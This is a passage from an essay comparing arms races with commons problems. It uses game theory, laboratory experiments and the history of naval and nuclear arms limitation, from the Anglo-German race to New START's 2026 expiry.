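But there is always another equilibrium in which governments don't believe each other's messages, and sincere governments are sometimes harmed by trusting a rival. Baliga and Sjöström compare the groups of governments in their model with two British attempts to restrain Germany. In 1912 Winston Churchill proposed a pause in naval building, but Germany took a hawkish line and the race went on. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of the size of the British fleet, without intending to keep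 to it. Talk doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side already knows that the other will build regardless.

### When restraint invites expansion

A state can respond to a rival's hawkish move in kind or by backing down. Baliga and Sjöström's 2009 paper explains the difference by comparing a state's loss from acting peacefully toward a hawkish rival with its loss from a clash when both are hawkish. If the first loss is 10 and the second is 4, a rival's switch from peaceful to hawkish makes a hawkish choice worth 6 more relative to a peaceful one, so the choices are complements, as in a stag hunt. If the loss from a clash is 15 instead, the same switch makes a hawkish choice worth 5 less. The choices are then substitutes, as in Chicken, and a state that holds back encourages its rival to act hawkishly.

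In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) examined what determines those costs. Two states share a disputed territory, and each may send forces to take more of it. If only one sends forces, the other can concede or fight. If both do, they fight. The choices are complements when fighting does little harm, the side that moves first has a large advantage, and losing a piece of land hurts more than gaining the same amount helps. Otherwise they are substitutes. Making conflict more harmful can even make it more likely, because each side expects the other to concede. During the Berlin crisis, Khrushchev told an American visitor that the city was not worth a war to either country, "but you are the ones that have to cross a frontier".

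This result assumes a state that holds back can always avoid a fight by conceding. Baliga and Sjöström note that if the danger is a surprise attack, heavy losses from conflict and a large first-mover advantage could make the choices complements instead.

Some writers describe the Cold War as a series of games of Chicken, a game that Downs and colleagues ruled out as a model of arms races. The two views are compatible, because a move into disputed territory can force an immediate choice between conceding and fighting, while a build-up takes years and gives the rival time to match it. A rival is therefore more likely to respond to restraint with restraint in a build-up between frightened states than in a confrontation where war would be ruinous.

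Even in a build-up, a rival may respond to a particular weapon by building either more or fewer of its own. Downs and colleagues consider defences that make each of a rival's weapons 10% less effective. The rival now needs about 10% more weapons to achieve the same effect, so the effect costs about 10% more. If the rival accepts 10% less effect, it builds about as many weapons as before. It builds more if it accepts only 5% less, and fewer if it accepts 15% less. A state that switches from offensive to defensive weapons as a form of restraint therefore cannot assume that its rival will build less.

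### Build-ups that are not mistakes

Most of these models treat arms as something states use, or fear, in a war. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon gives them another purpose, influencing how states settle disputes in peacetime. A state that cuts its forces unilaterally may have to accept worse terms on a border, for instance, even if nobody attacks it. Two states can gain by limiting their forces together, but they cannot set the limit so low that either would prefer war. The arming that remains does not come from mistrust, so the kind of talk that prevents a race in Baliga and Sjöström's model would not remove it.

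Some arming is therefore a sensible response to real danger, and a government that stops may make war more likely. *Arms Races and the Opportunity for Peace* (1988) models conflict as a series of decisions and finds that arms races are neither necessary nor sufficient for war, and that the absence of a race can sometimes lead to violence. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) extends Fearon's 2018 model and argues that a greater technological advantage for attack, which scholars usually regard as dangerous, leads to better outcomes under certain conditions.

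Fearon's 2011 paper examines a rivalry between a state that wants only security and a "greedy" state that values conquest. The security seeker has no reason to arm unless the greedy state might, and the greedy state has no reason to pay for a large army if its rival will arm enough to make that army useless. Arms are therefore complements for the security seeker, which builds more when its rival does, and substitutes for the greedy state, which builds less. Neither can settle on a predictable policy, so each builds with some probability, and there is some risk of war. On average the security seeker ends up with more arms, so an observer who counted weapons could mistake it for the aggressor.

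The same split can appear between two states with identical aims once one falls behind. Suppose an attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's arms to win, and one state has five units while the other has four. The leader cannot win now, but it could if it built a sixth unit and the weaker state stayed at four. The leader therefore wants to build only if the weaker state does not, while the weaker state wants to build only if the leader does. When both are patient, the leader almost always holds back and the weaker state almost always builds, which brings them level. The weaker state builds in case the leader does, and its extra unit protects it without putting the leader at risk.

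## Whether the two problems are mathematically one

A herder grazes more animals when a neighbour cuts back, whereas a state in Richardson's model responds to a rival's arms cuts by cutting some of its own. Several writers have nevertheless treated overgrazing and arms races as one problem, and one formula describes either a pasture or a conflict, depending on a single term.

### A definition that covers both

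In 1980 the psychologist Robyn Dawes defined a "social dilemma" in a way that seems to fit both problems. Any number of people choose between cooperating and defecting. Each does better by defecting whatever the others do, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. It is a prisoner's dilemma that can have more than two players. Two herders choosing between three animals and four are in a social dilemma, and so are two states choosing between no arms and six units. Dawes stressed that understanding the problem does not solve it, because a player who foresees the outcome exactly still gains by defecting.

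Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, turns this idea into a checklist. The paper is partly about why rising productivity has not shortened the working week, but it applies the same checklist to arms and to AI. It has five conditions:

1. Several players decide independently.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and one player's defection harms the others.
3. Defecting pays better whatever the others do.
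4. Everyone prefers universal restraint to universal defection.
5. Nobody can enforce an agreement, for instance because there is no central authority or because cheating is too hard to detect.

Dasdan proves that when all five conditions hold, universal defection is the only equilibrium. Any player who shows restraint would gain by defecting, so an outcome with restraint cannot be an equilibrium. Dasdan then goes through ten cases, including the commons, the security dilemma, bank runs, space debris, climate change and AI development, and finds that all of them meet all five conditions. If so, a fisheries manager and an arms negotiator have the same options, because any remedy has to break at least one of the conditions.

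The bank run, at least, does not belong among the ten cases said to fit the checklist. A depositor gains by withdrawing if others are about to withdraw, but does better to stay if everyone else stays, so withdrawing does not always pay better. Bank runs therefore have two equilibria, like the troops at the border. The security dilemma fails to fit for the same reason when states arm purely from fear, since they would hold back if they were sure of each other. Dasdan acknowledges in the proof that without the third condition, universal restraint may also be an equilibrium. The checklist therefore fits arms races in which each side wants an advantage, but not those driven only by fear.

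The two problems look the same in a two-by-two table partly because limiting each player to two choices leaves out most of the responses that distinguish them. Four animals earn a herder more than three if the neighbour has three or four. But if the neighbour has six, three animals earn 9 and four earn only 8. When herders can choose any number, the best number therefore depends on how many the neighbour has, whereas in the arms example six units is always best.

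Dasdan cites the war between Russia and Ukraine as evidence about weapons. Both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on governing weapons. This is weak evidence about what states at peace could agree to, because two armies already at war have little reason to hold back.

### The arms race as a trap

*The Nuclear Arms Race and the Theory of Social Traps* (Costanza, 1984) takes a more psychological approach. In a social trap, people act against their own interests through a series of decisions that each seem rational. Costanza modeled the nuclear arms race as a dollar auction, a game Martin Shubik invented to study how conflicts escalate. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay.

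Suppose one player has bid $1 and the other's last bid was 95 cents. The second player loses 95 cents by quitting, but only 5 cents by raising to $1.05 and winning. Raising is worthwhile if it has more than a one in ten chance of ending the auction. The first player then faces the same choice, so the bidding continues. A. I. Teger ran the auction with students and academics, including experts on game theory, and found that they regularly bid more than a dollar. By then they were bidding to save face, recover what they had spent or punish the other bidder, and no longer hoped to make money. Each felt that the other was forcing them to continue.

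Costanza saw the United States and the Soviet Union as bidders for global dominance and security who had already spent more than the prize was worth. This dollar auction analogy captures how a race can outlast its original purpose, but it does not make the race a commons. Costanza's classification of traps, borrowed from the researchers John Cross and Melvin Guyer, puts them in separate categories. The prisoner's dilemma is an "externality" trap, in which other people's actions change the costs and benefits a person faces. The tragedy of the commons is a "collective" trap, in which the costs and benefits to individuals differ from those to the group. The dollar auction is neither, because it depends on what the bidders have already spent.

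Costanza proposed a global tax on new weapons to cover the difference between what they cost to build and the damage they could do. In the auction, a tax on bids would mean that a player needed a better chance of winning to justify raising. As with Frank's tax, the obstacle is that nobody can collect it from rival states.

### One formula for a pasture and a contest

A more exact link comes from the theory of contests. A contest is a game in which players spend effort to win a prize or a share of it, and the effort is lost either way. Let *x* be one player's effort, *X* the total effort of all the players, and *c* the cost of each unit. If the total effort produces *F*(*X*), and each player receives a share in proportion to effort, then each player earns

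(*x*/*X*)*F*(*X*) − *cx*

For a pasture, *F*(*X*) is *X*(*A* − *X*), where *A* is the number of animals at which the grass becomes worthless. The two *X*s cancel, leaving *x*(*A* − *X*) − *cx*. With *A* = 12 and *c* = 0, this is the herders' formula, *x*(12 − *X*).

For a contest, *F*(*X*) is a fixed prize, *V*, and each player earns *V*(*x*/*X*) − *cx*. The fraction *x*/*X* can be a share of the prize or the chance of winning all of it. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced this version in 1980, and others have since used it to study lobbying, lawsuits and research races.

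Suppose two players compete for a prize of 100 and each unit of effort costs 1. If the rival spends *y*, a player's best response is √(100*y*) − *y*. When *y* is 25, this is 50 − 25, or 25, so in equilibrium both spend 25. Each has an even chance of winning, worth 50, which leaves an expected gain of 25 after costs.

If each spent only 1, they would have even chances and would each net 49 on average. But the best response to a rival who spends 1 is to spend 9, which gives a 90% chance of winning and nets 81 on average. The rival's best response to 9 is to spend 21, and the first player's best response to that is just under 25. Two more rounds bring them to the equilibrium, where their combined spending equals half the prize.

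The pasture and the contest are wasteful for the same reason. Each player can get a larger share by putting in more effort, and ignores how much this shrinks everyone else's share. In both, the waste grows with the number of players. Two contestants keep 50 of the 100 between them, while ten would spend 9 each and keep only 10 in total.

A well-used pasture can work almost exactly like a contest. The herders earn 36 in total with six animals and 35 with seven. Around that level an extra animal hardly changes the total, so nearly all of its owner's gain comes from the neighbour, as if the herders were competing for a prize of about 36.

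A contest success function is the rule that turns players' efforts into chances of winning. Economists usually justify such rules with general principles about choice. Ewerhart's *Contest success functions* instead treats the contest as a common-pool resource problem and derives several of the standard rules that way, including Tullock's. The two problems are therefore close enough for mathematicians to carry results from one field to the other.

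### Where the shared formula stops

The two problems share a formula, but the players respond to each other differently. On the pasture, the neighbour replaces half of any cut. In the contest, if one player cuts its effort from 25 to 16, the other's best response falls slightly, from 25 to 24. The player who cuts back loses little, with a payoff of 24 instead of 25, while the rival's payoff rises from 25 to 36.

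The formula also always gives 0 to a player who makes no effort, so anyone can leave without being harmed. A herder who takes every animal off the pasture gets 0, as does a contestant who doesn't compete. In the arms example, the payoff depends on the difference between the two forces, so a state with no arms gets −36 if its rival builds six units. No choice of *F*(*X*) can reproduce that payoff.

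A contest can be more like an arms race if losing it does harm. Suppose the winner gains 40 and the loser loses 60. How much the players spend depends only on the gap between winning and losing, which is still 100, so both still spend 25. But each now averages −35 instead of 25, and a player who drops out loses 60. An observer who saw only the spending could not tell this contest from the original one.

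*Strategically Equivalent Contests* (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2013) shows that this can happen in many ways. It calls two contests strategically equivalent if the players' best responses are the same in both. In one such pair, the winner of either contest pays for its own effort, but the loser's payment differs. In the "limited liability" contest, the loser pays nothing, like an entrepreneur who borrows money and goes bankrupt. In the "full liability" contest, the loser pays for both players' efforts.

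With a prize of 90, players who care only about their average winnings spend 30 each in both contests. In the limited liability contest, each then has an even chance of gaining 60 or nothing, which is worth 30 on average. In the full liability contest, each has an even chance of gaining 60 or losing 60, which is worth nothing on average. If the players agreed to make no effort, each would have an even chance of the full prize in either contest, worth 45 on average. The agreement would be worth 15 to each player under limited liability and 45 under full liability, even though without it they spend the same amount in both contests.

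The pasture and the prize contest share a formula but not their best responses, so they differ more than the contests that Chowdhury and Sheremeta compare with each other. Even when two games produce identical behaviour, players can lose different amounts, so a shared formula is not enough to work out how much they would gain from a limit or where to set it. Herders would set the limit at six animals, whereas contestants would want to spend as close to nothing as possible.

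### Commons in the laboratory

In experiments, people can play both kinds of game for real money. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, studied commons games in which some groups could talk, some could punish each other, and some could talk once and then punish.

Ostrom (2009) explains the basic design in a published version of the Nobel lecture. Eight people each received tokens and divided them between an investment with a fixed return and a shared resource. The resource paid each person in proportion to their share of the tokens in it, so the game followed the formula above, with the fixed return they gave up as the cost. In equilibrium each person would put 8 tokens into the resource, for a total of 64, but the group would earn the most with a total of 36.

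*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) reports that people overused the resource when they could not communicate. Groups whose members had 10 tokens each earned 37% of the maximum, compared with about 40% at equilibrium. Groups whose members had 25 tokens each earned −3%, so on average they would have done better to leave the resource alone.

In the experiments with communication, the players first completed ten rounds without it. They could then meet face to face before deciding in private at their terminals. They learned the group's total after each round but not what any individual had done, and no outsider enforced their promises. *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* (Mestelman et al., 2014) reports that groups that could talk before every round reached nearly 100% of the best result with small endowments and about 60% with large ones, although in theory talking should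 have changed nothing. Groups with large endowments may have done worse because someone with 25 tokens can gain more by cheating and do more damage to the rest.

Later experiments had similar results. In a study published in *Science*, participants moved figures around a screen to collect tokens from a shared supply. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports that talking worked better than fines. The experiments show that people facing the payoffs of a social dilemma need not all defect, though they do not show that promises are enough among thousands of strangers.

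### Arms races in the laboratory

In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) put 228 students into pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, both players earned money from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1. Either could also pay AU$1.50 to strike. If the attacker had more rockets, the victim lost all earlier lottery earnings and 90% of any later ones. If they had equal numbers, a strike ruined both players.

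Strikes brought the attacker no money, so two players who cared only about their earnings would never strike and would have no reason to buy rockets. Arming was therefore not the dominant choice, and the game was not a social dilemma in Dawes's sense, but the players armed anyway. The researchers varied whether players could see each other's rockets, whether one started with half a rocket more, and whether they could also trade.

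| Version of the game | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal start, rockets visible** | 13 of 29 | AU$7.22 |
| **Equal start, rockets hidden** | 3 of 29 | AU$7.60 |
| **Unequal start, rockets visible** | 21 of 30 | AU$2.43 |
| **Unequal start, rockets visible, with trade** | 7 of 26 | AU$3.27 |

In the first version, 12 of the 29 pairs matched each other rocket for rocket until the end. One player got ahead in the other 17, and in nine of those the leader struck as soon as they were one rocket ahead. The unequal start led to more strikes even though the players spent only a third as much. They spent less partly because some races ended early in a strike, but the pairs who stayed at peace also spent little, AU$3.17 per player. Most of these peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets, too large for the weaker player to close in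 a single round.

Total spending was thus a poor guide to danger. In the commons experiments, a group that put fewer tokens into an overused resource was better off. In the rocket experiment, the pairs with the fewest rockets were the most likely to end in ruin, because the harm depended on who was ahead and by how much. When the rockets were hidden, players could not see an advantage and rarely risked a strike, so openness does not always help.

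These results come from students who played for about AU$30 and could not negotiate a limit, so the experiment cannot show whether talk would work as well between rivals as it did on the commons. *The Costs of Conflict* describes another experiment, in which players first chose how heavily to arm and then whether to cooperate or fight. In some versions, a fight did the same damage however many arms the players had. In others, the damage increased with their arms, and cooperation was nearly a third higher. Making the players' arms a shared danger therefore encouraged restraint, even though the players were still rivals.

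### Four tests for real cases

Since the label "social dilemma" covers problems that need different remedies, it is more useful to ask four things about a case.

The two problems differ in how a party would act without rivals. A lone herder still grazes six animals, while a lone state builds nothing and a lone contestant needs only a token effort. In practice, part of a military force would often exist even without a rival. Britain, for example, would have kept some warships to protect its shipping even if there had been no German fleet. An agreement between rivals can remove, at most, the part of a build-up that exists because of the rivalry.

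One can test whether the harm depends on the parties' total or on the difference between them by imagining that the total stays the same but some of it moves from one party to another. If little changes except who earns what, as with the herders, the parties can agree on a cap and trade shares of it. If the move lets one side defeat the other, a cap on the total is not enough, and the two sides have to agree on a ratio. Nuclear weapons don't fit neatly into either case, because a lead may threaten the weaker side while a war would harm both.

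Who has to join a limit depends on how others respond to restraint. If nine neighbours replace nine tenths of whatever one herder gives up, a limit that leaves out most users achieves little, but if rivals match cuts, two states can begin on their own. That response can also change while the formula stays the same. In the contest, raising one player's effort makes the other want to spend more when that effort is below 25, and less when it is above 25.

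The users of a commons can divide what is at stake into secure shares. The herders can take three animals each, and regulators divided the halibut fishery into individual quotas. Costanza points out that even in the dollar auction, two bidders who understood the game could agree that one would bid 5 cents and the other nothing, and then share the remaining 95 cents. Rivals cannot divide a military lead this way, because one side's lead is the other's shortfall. They can divide territory or trade, but each share is only as safe as its owner's ability to keep it. In the version of the rocket experiment with trade, players bargained over AU$7 in every round and received only their lottery winnings if they failed to agree. Pairs who stayed at peace split the AU$7 equally 89% of the time, yet they still spent an average of AU$3.63 each on rockets, because agreeing on how to divide the money didn't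 stop either player from striking.

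## Warships and missiles: arms races that were limited

Rival governments have sometimes tried to limit the weapons themselves. Their attempts to cap battleships and nuclear missiles are documented well enough to show what they bargained over and what they did after signing.

### Britain and Germany before 1914

In 1898 the Reichstag, Germany's parliament, passed a law providing for 19 battleships, and in 1900 it doubled the number to 38. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed both laws, wanted a fleet that Britain could defeat only by losing so many ships that other powers would overtake it. He did not expect to match the Royal Navy, but he thought this risk would force Britain to take Germany more seriously in colonial disputes.

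In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which had ten heavy guns instead of the usual four and was faster than any other battleship. Older battleships lost much of their value. Britain had the most of those, so its lead over Germany was now only a few ships of the new type. The table shows how many ships of this type (battleships and the faster battlecruisers) each government ordered in each year's programme, excluding those that British dominions and colonies paid for.

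| Programme year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| **1907** | 3 | 3 |
| **1908** | 2 | 4 |
| **1909** | 8 | 4 |
| **1910** | 5 | 4 |
| **1911** | 5 | 4 |
| **1912** | 4 | 2 |

Britain's Liberal government took office at the end of 1905 and cut the inherited plan of four ships a year to three, then two. Germany did not follow. In 1908 the Reichstag shortened the service life of battleships from 25 years to 20, which brought replacements forward and raised orders to four a year until 1911. Early in 1909 the Admiralty warned that Germany might be building even faster in secret. The British government at first committed itself to four ships, but newspapers and the Conservative opposition demanded eight, and it ordered all eight. Germany had placed some contracts early, but it never built the extra ships the Admiralty feared.

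Britain was clearly reacting to Germany, but there is less evidence that Germany was reacting to Britain. Germany ordered four ships a year whether Britain ordered two or eight, then ordered two in 1912, as its 1908 law had specified.

The historian Eckart Kehr, writing around 1930, traced the German fleet to domestic politics. Steelmakers wanted the orders, landowners accepted the ships in return for tariffs on imported grain, and both hoped that a popular navy would weaken the socialists. Tirpitz also preferred a schedule fixed by law, because it kept the Reichstag from bargaining over ships every year. Domestic politics explains why German building was so rigid, but not why Tirpitz designed the fleet for battle in the North Sea, where the obvious opponent was Britain.

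Talks failed because Britain wanted fewer German ships and Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality. From 1909 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, offered to slow building if Britain promised to stay neutral in a European war, but Britain would not make a promise that left France exposed. When Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin in February 1912, Germany was preparing to add three more battleships to its plans. The Kaiser and Tirpitz would delay the new ships but not drop them, and Britain offered only a pledge not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany.

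The next month Winston Churchill, who ran the Admiralty, announced that Britain would keep 60% more ships of the new type than Germany and would build two more for every one that Germany added to its existing plans. If Germany had ten ships and Britain sixteen, an eleventh German ship would bring Britain to eighteen, and Germany would be seven behind instead of six. From 1912 Germany put more of its money into the army. By one common count, Britain had 29 ships of the new type when war began in 1914, and Germany had 17. The race had slowed without a treaty, because Germany could not afford to compete with Britain at sea and with France and Russia on land.

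### Washington, 1922: bargaining over a ratio

After the war the competition moved to the Pacific. The United States was building a fleet to equal any in the world, Japan planned eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Britain, though deep in debt, had ordered four very large ships. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries scrap or cancel nearly 1.9 million tons of warships. The American share was 30 ships, half of them still under construction.

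The treaty of February 1922 kept most of this plan. It halted the building of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years, with a few exceptions, and limited each new one to 35,000 tons. It also capped each country's total tonnage.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| **Britain** | 525,000 | 135,000 |
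| **Japan** | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| **France** | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| **Italy** | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The first three rows give the 5:5:3 ratio that people remember the treaty for. Japan had wanted 7 tons for every 10 American tons and got 6. Japanese naval planners believed that an attacking fleet had to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's at 10 to 7, and 1.67 times as strong at 10 to 6. The difference between the two ratios therefore seemed to decide whether the United States could win a war near Japan. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's telegrams to its delegates and knew that Japan would settle for 6.

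Of the four tests for telling a commons from a contest, the one about totals and differences gives the clearest answer here. The United States and Japan could keep 840,000 tons of capital ships between them. Splitting the same total equally would have ended any American hope of defending the Philippines, while halving both fleets would have preserved the ratio and saved both countries money. Once the governments had agreed on who would be ahead and by how much, they could make deep cuts quite easily.

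Japan accepted the lower figure partly because the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. An American fleet would then have to cross the ocean to fight, with nowhere nearby to repair its ships. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a study of why governments negotiate such limits, treats this as a bargain in which each side gained a different advantage. The United States got more battleships, while Japan got a stronger position in Northeast Asia. Although only one navy could be ahead overall, each could be ahead in its own part of the ocean.

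### Cruisers, and Japan's withdrawal

The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on a navy's total. All five navies were soon building cruisers of about that size. In 1927 a conference in Geneva failed to limit them, because Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. A treaty signed in London in 1930 limited the United States to 18 heavy cruisers, Britain to 15 and Japan to 12.

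The new ratio was better for Japan than 10 to 6, but many Japanese officers still thought it too low. In November 1930 a nationalist shot and badly wounded the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, whose government had accepted the ratio. In 1934 Japan demanded the same ceiling as Britain and the United States. Both countries refused, and that December Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

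The three powers might have cut back in 1922 without a treaty. Congress was reluctant to pay for the American programme, the navy took about a third of Japan's national budget, and Britain could barely afford its new ships. *The Purposes of Arms Control* reports a general form of this objection, that negotiations simply ratify an existing balance of forces.

The cruisers are evidence against that view. If the navies had just run out of money or interest, they would hardly have started competing in the one large class of warship that the treaty didn't cap. The United States also gave up ships it had already spent a great deal on. It launched one battleship in 1921, stopped work when the ship was about three-quarters complete, and sank it as a target in 1924. So the treaty probably restrained battleship building, although it worked only as long as Japan's government was willing to accept an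 inferior position.

### Missiles and the defences against them

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One temporarily limited offensive missiles. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited the systems each side could use to shoot down the other's missiles.

One reason to limit missile defences, even though they only destroy other weapons, is that they can lead the other side to build more warheads. Suppose a country wants to be sure that 200 of its warheads would reach an enemy that had attacked it first. It has 1,000 and expects a surprise attack to destroy 800 of them, which would leave exactly 200. The enemy then builds defences that can stop 100 warheads. The country now needs 300 to survive the attack, and if it still expects to lose four fifths of its force, it must start with 1,500, which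 is 500 more than it has.

A limit on defences removes that reason. The argument assumes that the country insists on 200 warheads getting through. As Downs and colleagues showed, a rival that accepts fewer getting through may build no more than before, or even cut its total. The superpowers seem to have been closer to insisting on a fixed number, judging by how missile designers responded to Nike-Zeus. *The Purposes of Arms Control* adds that defences can make a crisis more dangerous, because a government that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to fire them first.

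The interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. It left the United States with 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. The United States accepted the lower number partly because it was ahead in bombers and in fitting several warheads to one missile. The agreement did not limit warheads, so the competition moved to them, as it had to cruisers, and both sides added thousands during the 1970s. The Senate disliked the unequal numbers, and Congress asked the president not to accept any future treaty that left American forces smaller than Soviet ones.

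### Seeking an advantage through arms control

*The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims in such negotiations, each based on a different theory of why wars happen. Supporters of disarmament blame the interests that profit from weapons and want to shrink those interests. Those who seek stability blame weapons that reward attack and want to restrict them. Others blame aggressive states and want agreements that leave peaceful states, meaning their own, with an advantage.

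Officials in the Nixon administration pursued the second and third aims at once. In 1969 Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, proposed Safeguard, a missile defence system with a dozen sites. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought that American computers and electronics would eventually produce much better defences than anything the Soviet Union could build. The State Department and the government's arms control agency wanted to ban such defences. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

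In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over money for the first phase of Safeguard, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not soon pay for more than the two sites in that phase, so they began to favour holding the Soviet Union to the same level. In April 1970 the United States proposed a limit of one or two sites for each side, and the Soviet Union immediately accepted in principle.

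Then Congress seemed likely to provide more money, and the Pentagon wanted to reopen the deal. In 1971 American negotiators asked for four sites to the Soviet Union's one, and later for two to one. Nixon and Kissinger eventually decided that Moscow would accept only equality. The treaty allowed each side two sites, which the parties later reduced to one each.

The limit was therefore close to what the US Congress was willing to fund anyway. The domestic explanation fits this case well, though unexpectedly, domestic politics held the Pentagon back. It is harder to know how far the treaty restrained the Soviet Union, because the evidence on Soviet motives is limited and mixed.

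The Soviet Union later broke the treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and some of President Reagan's officials tested its limits in order to develop more advanced defences. These actions count against what Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, call the common wisdom that states sign only treaties they would comply with anyway. A government has no reason to break a rule that already matches its plans. Egel and Vaynman point out that the violation neither ended the treaty nor stopped the two countries from agreeing in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles.

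At the insistence of Laird's side, which included officials in the Pentagon and on Kissinger's staff, the treaty nevertheless let either party withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. The officials who wanted an advantage could therefore see the treaty as a pause while American technology improved. The United States did withdraw, but only in 2002, after thirty years. This suggests that an agreement can restrain governments for a long time even if some of its negotiators hoped to escape it. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) still lists American missile defence among the motives for Russia's modernisation programme, because Russian leaders fear that it will eventually weaken their ability to retaliate.

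### New START

Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START in 2010. It was the eighth agreement since 1972 to limit the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, by the count in Knox (2026), *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and heavy bombers, and could have no more than 800 launchers and heavy bombers in total, deployed or not. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the limit of 800 was meant to prevent breakout, a rapid build-up by a party that abandons or evades an agreed limit.

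The two sides exchanged data on their forces, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases. They stopped inspecting when the pandemic began in 2020 and never resumed. In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. It has released no figures since, and President Putin suspended its participation in 2023. Kristensen and colleagues quote an American compliance report that found no large-scale Russian breach in 2024, though according to the report Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number" at times.

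In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the main limits for a year after New START expired. The United States had given no formal answer when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). President Trump said the country would seek a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty instead. Six days later Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said Russia would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did. RFE/RL reported that Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, said he knew of no informal agreement to keep them. In another statement, Yeaw called the treaty a "bad deal".

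Both Russia and the United States could expand their deployed nuclear forces. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60%. It could arm its bombers within days, but fully loading its submarines could take months, and changing its land-based missiles could take several years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, American missile submarines have each carried 20 missiles under New START instead of their original 24. Refilling the empty tubes on all 14 submarines would add 56 missiles. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* that the United States has about 3,700 warheads in its stockpile and has deployed about 1,770 of them.

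Americans disagree about whether the limits were worth keeping. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told senators that a one-year extension would buy time to prepare for China's build-up without a "rapid upload campaign" by Russia, TWZ reported. Her argument implies that the treaty was restraining Russia. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider 2026) defends letting it expire and quotes officials who said that Russia had already stopped implementing it. By their account, an extension would have bound only the United States, at a time when it might soon face two rivals with nuclear arsenals as large as its own.

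Russia's behaviour since then does not show whether the treaty's limits constrained it. In spring 2026 it still appeared to be within the old limits, as one would expect if they merely matched what it wanted. But Russia says that its restraint depends on American restraint, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that both countries planned their modernisation programmes on the assumption that neither would exceed the limits. A treaty can therefore keep shaping forces for years after it ends. The forces that both countries deploy once they have had time to change those plans would be a better test.

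### Choosing to need fewer weapons

Part of the pressure to build comes from what a government wants its weapons to do. American planners have long wanted to be able to limit the damage from a nuclear war by destroying enemy missiles on the ground or in flight. If they assign two warheads to each enemy silo, they need 200 more warheads when a rival builds 100 silos. In Richardson's terms, such a plan raises *k*, the strength of a state's reaction to its rival's arms.

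In August 2026 officials described a review of American nuclear strategy that might relax this requirement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) says such requirements are a major cause of arms races and suggests that relaxing them could help avoid a race in long-range weapons with Russia and China. The change would not need a treaty, but the same review puts more emphasis on shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START never covered and of which Russia has many more than the United States. Competition could therefore shift to these weapons, as it once shifted from battleships to cruisers.

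A new treaty would also have to deal with China, which has more than 600 warheads. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 each. Freezing all three stockpiles at their current size would leave China with roughly an eighth as many warheads as either of the other two countries. An equal ceiling would require very deep American and Russian cuts, a large Chinese build-up, or some of each. Japan faced a much smaller gap in 1922 and still came to resent it. China says the United States and Russia should cut first.

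The three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but agreed on no reductions and no timetable for talks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds to expect formal negotiations, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

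## Halibut, fallout and orbital debris: shared harm among rivals

Negotiators limiting battleships and missiles had to settle how one side's forces would compare with the other's. Rivals can sometimes make a narrower agreement to stop a harm they all suffer while they continue to compete. The nuclear powers did this with radioactive fallout, and some governments are trying to do it with debris from destroyed satellites. The opposite happened in Alaska, where a limit that protected a shared stock of halibut led to a race among the boats.

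### Halibut: a cap without shares

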